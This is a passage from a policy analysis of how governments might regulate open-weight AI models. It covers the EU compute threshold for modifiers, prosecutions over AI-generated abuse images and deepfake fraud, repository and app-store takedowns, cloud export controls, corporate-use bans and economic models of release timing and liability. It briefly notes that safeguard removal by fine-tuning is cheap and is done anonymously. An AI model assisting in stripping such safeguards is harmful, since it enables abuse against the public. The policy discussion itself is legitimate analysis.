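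The European Commission judges whether a modification is significant mainly by the computing power it used. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers when they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Modifiers who cannot find the original figure can use a fixed threshold instead. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this threshold as a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for models in the Act's highest risk class, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

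Removing a model's refusals takes far less training than the threshold. If the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train and a hobbyist used 10<sup>20</sup> to modify it, the hobbyist would have to do 100,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that responsibility for compliance seems to stay with the original provider below the threshold, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Commission's FAQ says that even a modifier above the threshold need only document the changes and the new training data.

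The Commission set the threshold high so that the many firms adapting models for ordinary purposes would not have to do the paperwork of a large AI company. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, criticise the draft version of the one-third rule. They argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and some changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of sensitive documents, involve no training at all. They also describe someone who fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech from 4chan, much as Kilcher did with GPT-4chan. If the law ignored such a modifier, nobody would have to assess the new risks, since the original developer may not know that the new model exists.

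Their alternative keeps the compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the change. A modifier would become a provider by exceeding the threshold or by creating a major new risk. Such a modifier would also count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law, so a company would not face two different definitions.

This is a better test of danger, and it would formally cover the hobbyist. It would also be less predictable, because two reasonable companies could scan the same change and disagree about the risk. It would mainly affect companies with a known name and address. Somebody who removes safeguards on purpose and uploads the result anonymously is unlikely to do a consequence scan, and the Commission cannot fine them without knowing who they are.

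### How police have caught people who used AI locally

Police have caught people who ran open models at home, mostly because those people contacted somebody else. In May 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with using the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. He had allegedly sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. The police then searched his laptop and found images and the prompts used to make them, without needing records from the model's developer.

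The case also shows that identifying the person responsible may not be enough to sustain every charge. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, holding that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home when it does not depict a real child. The charges of producing and distributing them remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

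Sellers of illegal images give police further chances to catch them. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who allegedly ran a website selling access to AI-generated abuse images. The investigation spread to 19 countries, and by February 2025 Europol had announced 25 arrests and 273 identified suspects. In Britain, Hugh Nelson offered to make images for an undercover officer and received an 18-year sentence in October 2024 for this and other offences. He had used commercial 3D software with AI features, so his case concerns AI on a private computer more than open weights.

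Fraud cases provide weaker evidence about open models because the police seldom announce which model a gang used, and prosecutors can usually prove fraud without knowing. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over romance scams worth about $46 million. Gang members had allegedly used AI to change their faces on video calls. Officers raided the gang's office and seized computers and phones, as they might have done if the gang had used no AI.

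These arrests refute the strong form of the sceptics' premise, that nobody can find people who misuse local copies. But court records omit offenders who were never caught, so they do not show how often the police succeed. A person who makes illegal images and never shares them may escape notice indefinitely. Identifying a suspect may also achieve little if the suspect lives in a country that will not cooperate.

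### The case for regulating only use

Some people conclude that the law should punish harmful uses of models rather than regulate the models themselves. The essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* argues that nobody can unpublish weights, so governments should regulate what people do with a model, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but it has no special rules for making hammers. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, would benefit from this approach, but the analogy should still be judged on its merits.

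Ordinary criminal law works without controlling most tools. Burglars can buy crowbars and fraudsters can buy phones, but the police catch enough of them to keep both crimes within limits. A rule about models would also burden many people who will never harm anyone. The prosecutions for illegal images fit this view well, since the police needed a law against the conduct and a suspect, and did not need to control Stable Diffusion.

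But rules on use can also be burdensome. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes the objection that regulating by use often covers far more activity than regulating models. A rule on the most powerful models might affect a dozen companies, while rules for AI in hiring, lending, medicine and schools affect a large part of the economy. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating models or uses. These companies are easy to find, but regulating them would not help to find hobbyists.

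Whether punishing misuse is enough depends greatly on how often an offender has to act. Suppose the police have an independent 2% chance of catching a fraudster after each attempt. The chance of catching the fraudster within *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 2% after one attempt, 18% after 10, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. An arrest also prevents the fraudster's later attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a gang in a safe country may be equally safe every time, but repetition still gives the police many more opportunities.

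If one attack causes a catastrophe, there may be no second attempt to investigate. Even if the police were certain to catch someone who released a deadly pathogen, the arrest would come after the deaths. The threat of prison might not deter a person who expected to die in the attack. Jeremie Harris, who advises governments on AI security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most extreme risks call for rules on the model itself, while others call for rules on its applications (testimony published by openparliament.ca).

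Supporters of use-only regulation can reply that catastrophes take preparation, and that criminal law already covers attempts, conspiracies and the possession of biological weapons. An attacker may have to buy equipment, recruit helpers or run tests, and each step gives the police a chance to intervene, though they can miss it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was one of the victims. A capable model could make preparations harder to detect by replacing some of the helpers and preventing some of the failed experiments that might otherwise have attracted attention.

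The hammer analogy therefore works for fraud and harassment but is weak for mass killing. Governments already control some tools that could kill many people in a single misuse. The EU, for example, restricts sales to the public of products with more than a certain concentration of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser ingredient used in the Oklahoma City bomb.

Buytaert, who generally favours open weights, accepts a similar exception. He would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would.

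## Enforcing against hosts, cloud providers and commercial users

Most people need ordinary businesses to download or run a model. A government can order those businesses to stop helping, even though police may never find the person who misuses a model and a developer cannot switch off published weights. The sceptics' fifth premise is that users can simply avoid these businesses.

Whether that defeats the policy depends on the government's aim, which might be to eliminate every copy of a model or only to make large-scale use costly or unlawful. *Model Panic*, a defence of open models from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, asks whether restricting one provider really controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". The think tank means this as a criticism, but for some harms, controlling who can use a model easily would help a great deal.

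Suppose that after a model is blocked, each person or group that wants it still has a 20% chance of getting it. If 10,000 people want it to make fake nude pictures of classmates, about 8,000 fail. If ten groups want it to help with a biological weapon, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. The block prevents most of the harassment but hardly reduces the danger of an attack.

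### Trying to make a file vanish

Film studios also sued the hacker magazine *2600* in New York to suppress DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program in the California trade secret case. In August 2000 a federal judge barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere, and an appeals court upheld the order. By then hundreds of other websites had the code. Protesters printed it on T-shirts, and a mathematician found a prime number whose digits encoded the program. Free software that does the same job is still easy to find.

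Files for 3D-printed guns followed much the same course. In May 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to remove the files because posting them might have broken arms export rules. The group complied, but other people put the files on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. By 2020 anonymous designers had published plans for a semi-automatic gun that was much more useful than the original pistol.

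These cases and the leaked and withdrawn models described earlier suggest that enforcement is unlikely to remove every copy of a popular file. The comparison fits small AI models, such as image generators that run on a gaming computer, better than the largest ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model quickly would take the memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards. Most people who have the file would need to rent servers to use it, and the companies that rent them out are much easier to regulate than the file.

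### Making a file harder to use

Studies of website blocking give the best measurements of how well enforcement can achieve this more modest aim. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith, Rahul Telang and colleagues compared British internet users before and after courts ordered internet providers to block pirate film and music sites.

| Sites blocked | Date | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (The Pirate Bay) | May 2012 | Little change in total piracy and no increase in legal viewing |
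| 19 | Late 2013 | Former users of the blocked sites used paid streaming sites 12% more |
| 53 | November 2014 | Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90% and total piracy by 22% among affected users, who visited paid streaming sites 6% more |

When courts blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users moved to other pirate sites, copies of the same site, or virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is. A larger share of people gave up looking when courts blocked many sites at once. Similarly, Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that closing Germany's most popular pirate streaming site in 2011 reduced piracy only briefly. The studies of British users came from a Carnegie Mellon University research programme that received money from the film industry. The industry had an interest in showing that blocking works, but the finding that the first block failed went against that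 interest.

A regulator should therefore expect little from removing a model from one repository and more from removing it everywhere at once. But 78% of the piracy survived even the largest British block, and models are harder to block than films in two ways. A block hinders film pirates each time they want a new film, but someone who wants a particular model needs to download it only once. Film pirates could also switch to Netflix, whereas a criminal who wants a model without safeguards has no legal substitute.

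Enforcement has been more effective against companies than against files. The DVD decryption program DeCSS remained available, but the studios kept American companies from building a business on DVD copying. A court stopped 321 Studios from selling its copying software in February 2004, and the company closed that August. RealNetworks launched a similar product in 2008, lost an injunction the next year and eventually paid $4.5 million to settle. People could still copy DVDs with free programs, so the rulings had much more effect on what companies sold than on how much people copied.

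Napster is a useful comparison for hosted models. Its users kept music files on their own computers, but its central servers held the index of who had which song. After a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2001, Napster shut down its service, and many users moved to programs such as Grokster that needed no central index. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Grokster had sought to attract former Napster users, and it soon shut down. A similar rule would apply to someone who advertised a modified model for fraud, but not to a repository or developer that never encouraged crime. File sharing continued through BitTorrent, and piracy became less attractive partly because cheap legal music services appeared.

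Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that run without a company operating them and mix people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell whose is whose. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Nobody could delete the programs, but incoming money fell 68% over the next 30 days, according to the analytics company Chainalysis. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covered property, and the court held that programs nobody could own, control or change were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

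Published weights also keep working without their maker, so sanctions on a model might fail for a similar reason. A law that forbade companies to host or use a named model would avoid that problem because it would regulate what companies do, regardless of who owns the file. Tornado Cash was in one respect easier to control than a model, because cryptocurrency exchanges can see on the public blockchain which coins have passed through it and refuse them. A bank that receives a fraudulent email can seldom tell which model wrote it.

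### What each intermediary can do

| Intermediary | What it can see | What the law can order | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Accounts, downloads and the weights themselves | Removing a model and its copies | Another repository, BitTorrent or a private copy |
| Cloud or inference provider | The customer and the computing power used, and sometimes the prompts | Refusing to run a model or serve a customer | A foreign provider or their own hardware |
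| App store | The app and its publisher | Removing the app in one country | A website, a foreign account or an app they already have |
| Payment processor | The seller and the payments | Refusing the seller | Cryptocurrency or free downloads |
| Corporate user | Its own software, though perhaps not the models inside products it buys | Ending or disclosing its use of a model | A renamed model, or a supplier that hides the model's origin |

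### Repositories and the Civitai ban

Because a repository holds the files, it could use the parentage tests described earlier to compare an uploaded model's weights with those of a prohibited one, and catch a copy that someone had fine-tuned and renamed. In the EU, a repository can lose its legal protection if it knows that it hosts illegal content and does nothing. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites against many civil claims over what users post, and a repository would probably invoke it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, but it doesn't cover the models that produce them.

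The repository ban with the best data covered models that imitate real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University searched Hugging Face and Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models imitated women, and many carried signs that their makers intended them for sexual images. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the victim and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

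Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Its card processor had just dropped it over sexual content, and Civitai told users that it needed stricter rules to satisfy other payment companies. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act. By July the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If that count is comparable with the Oxford count, about a seventh of the models had reappeared there within two months.

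So the ban did not make the models disappear, but it may well have made them harder to use. Civitai had offered search, sample pictures and image generation in the browser, and people who found a copy elsewhere lost most of these conveniences. The best test would be to compare how many fake images people made before and after the ban, but nobody appears to have measured this. A determined abuser could also train a new model of the victim in 15 minutes, so Civitai could make abuse less convenient but not technically difficult.

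### App stores, payment companies and image sites

App stores control how most people reach a chatbot on their phones, but not the model's weights. On 28 January 2025, for example, the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and on 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. People who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it.

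The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model remained on Hugging Face throughout. The head of Hugging Face had said a few days earlier that developers had already made more than 500 modified versions, which together had been downloaded 2.5 million times. American cloud companies were also starting to offer R1. The Italian authority objected to DeepSeek's handling of personal data, so the continued availability of the weights isn't evidence that Italy tried and failed to suppress them. An Italian company that runs R1 on its own server sends no data to DeepSeek, so moving users from the app to a local copy arguably resolves the authority's concern.

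A similar action in South Korea achieved more. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's recommendation, then changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. A developer that wants customers in a country has a reason to cooperate, even after releasing the weights.

Websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images are more exposed to enforcement than repositories because they sell a service. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. According to the complaint, such sites rely on open-source image models adapted using pornography. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. The city achieved this without having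 to find every copy of the underlying models.

But other sites met the demand. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 such sites and found that together they had about 18.5 million visitors a month and might be making up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the sites, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. A handful of American companies could have cut off most of the market at once, which suggests that the authorities had hardly begun to use the pressure available to them. The evidence from Britain suggests that acting against all 85 sites together would do more than pursuing them one by one.

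Payment companies may have the most influence over sellers. In 2011 a team of American computer scientists bought pills, counterfeit goods and software advertised in spam emails, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the products. Sellers find it much harder to replace a bank than to register a new web address. Similarly, in the Civitai case, years of complaints had not produced a ban, but one followed shortly after a processor's refusal. However, processors can also cut off lawful material simply because they find it embarrassing, and their customers have little chance to appeal. They also have no influence over hobbyists who remove a model's safeguards and give the result away.

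### Cloud providers and export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Current American rules exempt published software, which makes the weights themselves a poor chokepoint. The Commerce Department kept that exemption when it wrote a rule on model weights in January 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule also generally excluded models derived from open-weight ones. Commerce abandoned the rule that May, but the exemption for published software remains.

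The regulations treat software as published only if anyone can pass it on without restriction, so WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) concluded that the exemption would depend on an open model's licence terms. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Commerce could argue that such a model is not fully published, although restricting commercial use is different from restricting who can pass the file on.

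Commerce could also narrow the exemption. It did so in 2020 for gun files that are ready to load into a printer or machine tool, which remain under export control even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous models would make it unlawful for an American repository to offer the weights to foreigners without a licence. However, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech. The exception also would not remove existing copies from the internet, just as the gun rule did not.

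Export law is even less able to restrict Chinese weights, because an American who downloads Kimi K3 from a Chinese server is importing it. Putting the developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List does not help much either, because the list restricts what others may supply to a company but not what the company gives away. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept publishing models.

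Controlling computing power is more promising, because a published model still needs chips to run. On 19 November 2026 Commerce began to require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where Commerce fears buyers divert them to China. It may slow Chinese developers when they train their next models or serve current ones to customers, but it does little to stop an American or a European from running a copy.

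The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, could go further. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, quotes a definition of cloud services that includes any service letting a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. If that definition becomes law, Commerce could presumably require a licence before a foreign customer ran a dangerous open-weight model on American cloud servers. The exemption for published weights would not matter, because the controlled item would be the chip.

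How well cloud companies could enforce such a rule depends on the service they sell. An inference provider runs the model itself, so it knows which model it offers and can see the prompts. A regulator could check the provider's price list to see whether it had dropped a banned model. A company that rents out bare servers knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it doesn't normally inspect their files. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but the rule never took effect.

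Cloud companies have the most control over the largest models, which are generally also the most capable. That control weakens as smaller models improve. By the estimate discussed earlier, models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by perhaps six months to a year, so control over servers may delay widespread access to a given ability by about that long. The delay is shorter for criminals who can rent servers from a careless provider or use stolen accounts.

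### Companies that use the models

A government can also ban companies from using a model. Tech Policy Press quotes AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights. The article responds that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though criminals break the law, and that a ban would still deter ordinary firms.

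Both are largely right, because they describe different users. A company has a known address, money to lose, auditors, and employees who may report it, while an individual with a file on a laptop has none of these. The American ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky relied on that difference. The Commerce Department forbade the company to sell its software in the United States from July 2024 and to update existing copies from September, but did not penalise people who kept using it. The restrictions worked because Kaspersky was a vendor and its product needed frequent updates. Open weights need neither a vendor nor updates, so a ban on a model would have to forbid its use directly.

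In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a ban on such payments would not have affected them.

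The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove such equipment. The chairmen think models will be even harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies linked to foreign adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk.

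A bill of materials would address the main loophole in a ban on corporate use, which is that banned models can be embedded in purchased software. A hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that it contains Qwen, and the supplier may have bought a component from another company. A supplier that had to certify the origin of its models would risk a fraud charge if it lied, and investigators could check its claims with the parentage tests described earlier. The government already knows how to enforce this kind of duty against its contractors.

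These measures would suit a government worried about dependence on China, hidden flaws in hospital software or the handling of customers' data, but they would do very little about crime. The chairmen describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A procurement rule would not have stopped that attacker. A ban on corporate use could even make such attacks a little easier if it kept banks from testing their own systems with the same model.

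### Offshore hosts, lost benefits and retaliation

The most obvious way to get around an American or European order is to use a host elsewhere. Alibaba runs a repository called ModelScope, and Chinese cloud companies offer Chinese models. The day after Commerce's June order against Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and Lawfare reports that the company advertised access to the model without borders. A government could order internet providers to block foreign repositories, but evidence from Britain suggests that it would have to block many at once and that much of the traffic would continue.

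A Tech Policy Press article proposes cooperating with China to deal with offshore hosts, as the United States already does against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Cooperation is plausible against models that help with biological weapons, since both governments would be in danger. It is less likely against hacking tools, which each government may want to use itself. The article also suggests requiring safety testing for any model sold in the American market, to give Chinese developers a reason to comply. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also prefers mandatory testing to a ban based on nationality.

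Even a company that gives its models away can value market access. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese developers' strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. If the United States shut those services out, a developer could lose revenue it had counted on when it decided to publish. That risk is a deterrent for Moonshot or Alibaba, but not for an anonymous uploader with nothing to sell.

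Restrictions also burden people who use the models for good purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) lists sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing among legitimate uses, and warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that export controls would force developers to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access as people now understand it. It recommends assessing each model and restricting only those with dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Stout opposes export controls on similar grounds but argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

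The objection about lost benefits is strong against a broad ban on Chinese or open-weight models, but much weaker against a ban on one model shown to be dangerous. Airbnb could replace Qwen with another model after some months of work. Customers would barely notice, although the company might pay more. The loss would be much greater for a university laboratory that needed the weights themselves and could not find a comparable American model.

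China could also respond with restrictions of its own. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights, while Washington prepared to put more Chinese companies on the Entity List. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). If China later stopped its companies from publishing their best models, American firms would lose a source of cheap models and American regulators would have fewer dangerous models to act against, but copies of models already released would still circulate in both countries.

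## How competition changes the best time to release: the economic models

A developer with a rival has to weigh the liability it might face against the customers it might lose by waiting. The sceptics' sixth premise is that developers lose out to competitors if they delay, so they release early even when they expect to pay for some of the resulting harm. In most of the recent economic models of this choice, rivals release too early, but in some there are also conditions under which they wait. The results depend largely on whether a developer can withdraw its product and, if it cannot, whether it has to pay for the harm the product continues to cause.

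### Two firms with an uncertain product

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a two-period model of one firm whose AI product may be unsafe. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the harm. The firm can release the product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and then decide whether to release it. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one may also pass.

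An immediate release brings in profit sooner and shows for certain whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it before the second period and causes no more harm. The release therefore works as an experiment, from which the firm can learn more than it would from a poor test.

The paper then adds a second firm with a similar product. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to data from early users, a leading developer's use of its own AI to help build the next version, and the cost to customers of switching. The safety of the two products is also correlated because developers use much the same methods, so each firm can learn about its own product by watching its rival's.

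Let *λ* be the chance that a product is unsafe and *L* the liability for an unsafe product, and set one period's profit from the whole market at 1. On average, a product released without testing earns the following in its first period:

*E = (1 − λ) − λL*

Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases where *E* is negative, so that two firms acting together might prefer to wait. A firm acting alone may still release immediately to gain an advantage in the second period. With a perfect test, that advantage is worth

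*P = δ × (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) × (k − ½)*

Here *δ* is the weight of the second period relative to the first, and *k* is the market share that a lone first mover keeps. The correlation *ρ* runs from 0, when the safety of one product reveals nothing about the safety of the other, to 1, when both are safe or neither is. The middle part of the formula is the probability that both products are safe, which matters because a head start only helps against a competitor that eventually arrives.

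The outcome depends on how *P* compares with the size of the first-period loss:

- If *P* is larger than the loss, each firm releases immediately, whatever the other does.
- If *P* is between half the loss and the whole loss, each firm does best by doing the same as the other.
- If *P* is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

Half the loss matters because two firms that release together share the market, and so each bears only half of it.

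### An example with two developers

The following numbers are invented, but the calculations use the paper's formulas. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The whole market yields a profit of $10 million a period, an unsafe product costs its seller $45 million for each period of use, and the test is perfect. Both periods count equally.

A monopolist that waits has an 80% chance of earning $10 million, or $8 million on average. If it releases now, it expects to lose $1 million in the first period ($8 million of profit minus $9 million of liability). If it can withdraw an unsafe product, it then expects to earn $8 million in the second period, for a total of $7 million, so it does better by waiting.

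Now suppose two developers' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and a developer that releases before the other keeps 80% of the market. The table shows what one of them expects to earn, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 4 | 1.6 |
| Developer releases now | 5.4 | 3.5 |

If both developers wait, they split the monopolist's $8 million and earn $4 million each. A developer that releases first alone loses $1 million in the first period but expects 80% of $8 million in the second, so it earns $5.4 million and leaves its rival $1.6 million. Releasing now is better whatever the rival does. Both therefore release and earn $3.5 million each, which is less than if both had waited.

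Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Neither developer in the example is short of money or expects to escape a lawsuit. Liability that makes a monopolist wait does not make two competitors wait. This strongly supports the sceptics' premise, at least when the first mover keeps 80% of the market.

If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, a developer that releases alone earns $3.8 million, less than the $4 million it would earn if both waited. But if its rival releases, it earns $3.5 million by releasing too and $3.2 million by waiting. Both developers would prefer that neither released, yet each will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. In this example, the race can happen when the first mover keeps between about 56% and 62.5% of the market. Below that range, both developers wait.

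Fast copying therefore has two opposite effects on when a developer releases. The developer may see little point in holding back a product that a rival will match within months. But it also has only those months to build a lead by releasing first, so it may gain little unless early customers find it hard to switch. The sceptics cannot assume both that rivals catch up almost immediately and that being first is always very valuable.

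Similar products make a race more likely. When the safety of the two products is perfectly correlated, a developer that releases first while its rival waits gains $1.4 million more than if both waited. If the safety of the products were unrelated, it would gain $0.92 million more. With perfect correlation, a developer whose product is safe knows that its rival also has a safe product to sell.

### When the developer cannot withdraw its product

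These calculations depend heavily on the ability to withdraw. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can stop all further harm by leaving the market, which is roughly true of a hosted model. They note that a monopolist learns nothing useful from an irreversible release, because it can no longer act on what it learns. They do not rework the two-firm case for such a release, but the example makes this easy.

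Suppose the developer publishes its weights, and an unsafe product causes the same harm in both periods. A monopolist that releases now expects to lose $1 million in each period, or $2 million in total. Waiting was already better by $1 million when the monopolist could withdraw the product, and publishing the weights raises that advantage to $10 million.

With two developers, the result depends on whether they pay for the harm in the second period. The table again shows one developer's expected earnings in millions of dollars.

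| | Can withdraw | Cannot withdraw, pays for harm in both periods | Cannot withdraw, never pays for second-period harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It releases alone | 5.4 | −3.6 | 5.4 |
| Both release | 3.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Only its rival releases | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Result | Both release | Both wait | Both release |

A developer that releases alone and pays for all the harm loses $1 million in the first period. In the second, it expects to earn $6.4 million from its share of the market but owe $9 million in liability, for an overall loss of $3.6 million. Waiting is therefore better whatever its rival does. Irreversibility can thus make a developer more careful, though people often assume the opposite about open weights.

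A developer that never has to pay for second-period harm has the same incentives as one that can withdraw its product, but the public is worse off because an unsafe product keeps causing harm. A developer could avoid paying if it went bankrupt or if victims could not trace the harm to its model.

Liability can prevent the race even if it covers only part of the harm. In the example, a developer that expects to pay for more than 42% of the second-period harm will wait whatever its rival does. If it expects to pay for between about 16% and 42%, it will wait only if it expects its rival to wait too. A court system that makes developers pay for half of the second-period harm could be enough, although the percentage needed would change if the example used different numbers.

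A foreign rival that expects to pay nothing for harm releases immediately. A domestic developer that would have to pay for the harm in both periods still does better by waiting, since it earns $1.6 million instead of losing $1 million. But both products have the same flaw, and Choi and colleagues assume the total harm is the same whether one firm or two sell an unsafe product. The domestic developer would then lose customers by waiting, without making anyone safer. In practice, a second release could do some additional harm, for example by reaching people who don't use the foreign product.

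The two-period set-up also assumes that everyone learns by the end of the first period whether a released product is safe. With an open-weight model, a rival or a court may learn of the danger much later, because criminals who run the model on their own machines have no reason to report what it can do.

### Waiting for a rival to experiment

Competition can also make firms wait too long. If the products are similar and the tests are poor, each firm wants its rival to release first and reveal whether both products are safe.

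Suppose in the example that liability is $60 million, the test catches 80% of unsafe products, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and both developers can withdraw an unsafe product. If only one developer releases immediately, it expects to earn $0.8 million, while its rival, which waits and enters only if the product is safe, expects $3.2 million. If both wait and test, each expects $1.84 million. Each would expect $2 million if both released immediately, but neither will, because each expects more from waiting while the other releases.

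Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In practice, a developer might wait and let a competitor discover which safeguards people can break. In the cases they study in most detail, as the danger grows, firms go from racing to release to waiting too long. If it grows further, even firms acting together would not release immediately.

But more waiting is a mistake only when a release is a useful experiment. If the developers in this second example could not withdraw their products and had to pay for harm in both periods, they would expect to lose a combined $8 million by releasing immediately, so waiting would be best for both. The risk that competition makes firms too cautious therefore applies mainly to hosted models, which developers can withdraw.

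### How much liability is enough

Full liability can discourage useful releases, as the earlier example of a free model showed. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist makes the socially best choice when

**liability = harm × profit ÷ (profit + benefit to consumers).**

Suppose that, in the original example, consumers gain $20 million a period from a safe product, in addition to what the developer earns. The developer then receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. The liability of $45 million would be right if an unsafe product caused $135 million of harm per period. Society would then gain an average of $24 million if the developer waited and $21 million if it released immediately. Both figures are three times what the developer would earn.

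Under this rule, the developer of the free model would owe only about 1.6% of the harm, because it earned $5 million from a model worth $300 million to its users. The rule addresses the objection that liability punishes generosity, but it would leave most victims without compensation from the developer. A government could make up the difference with public money.

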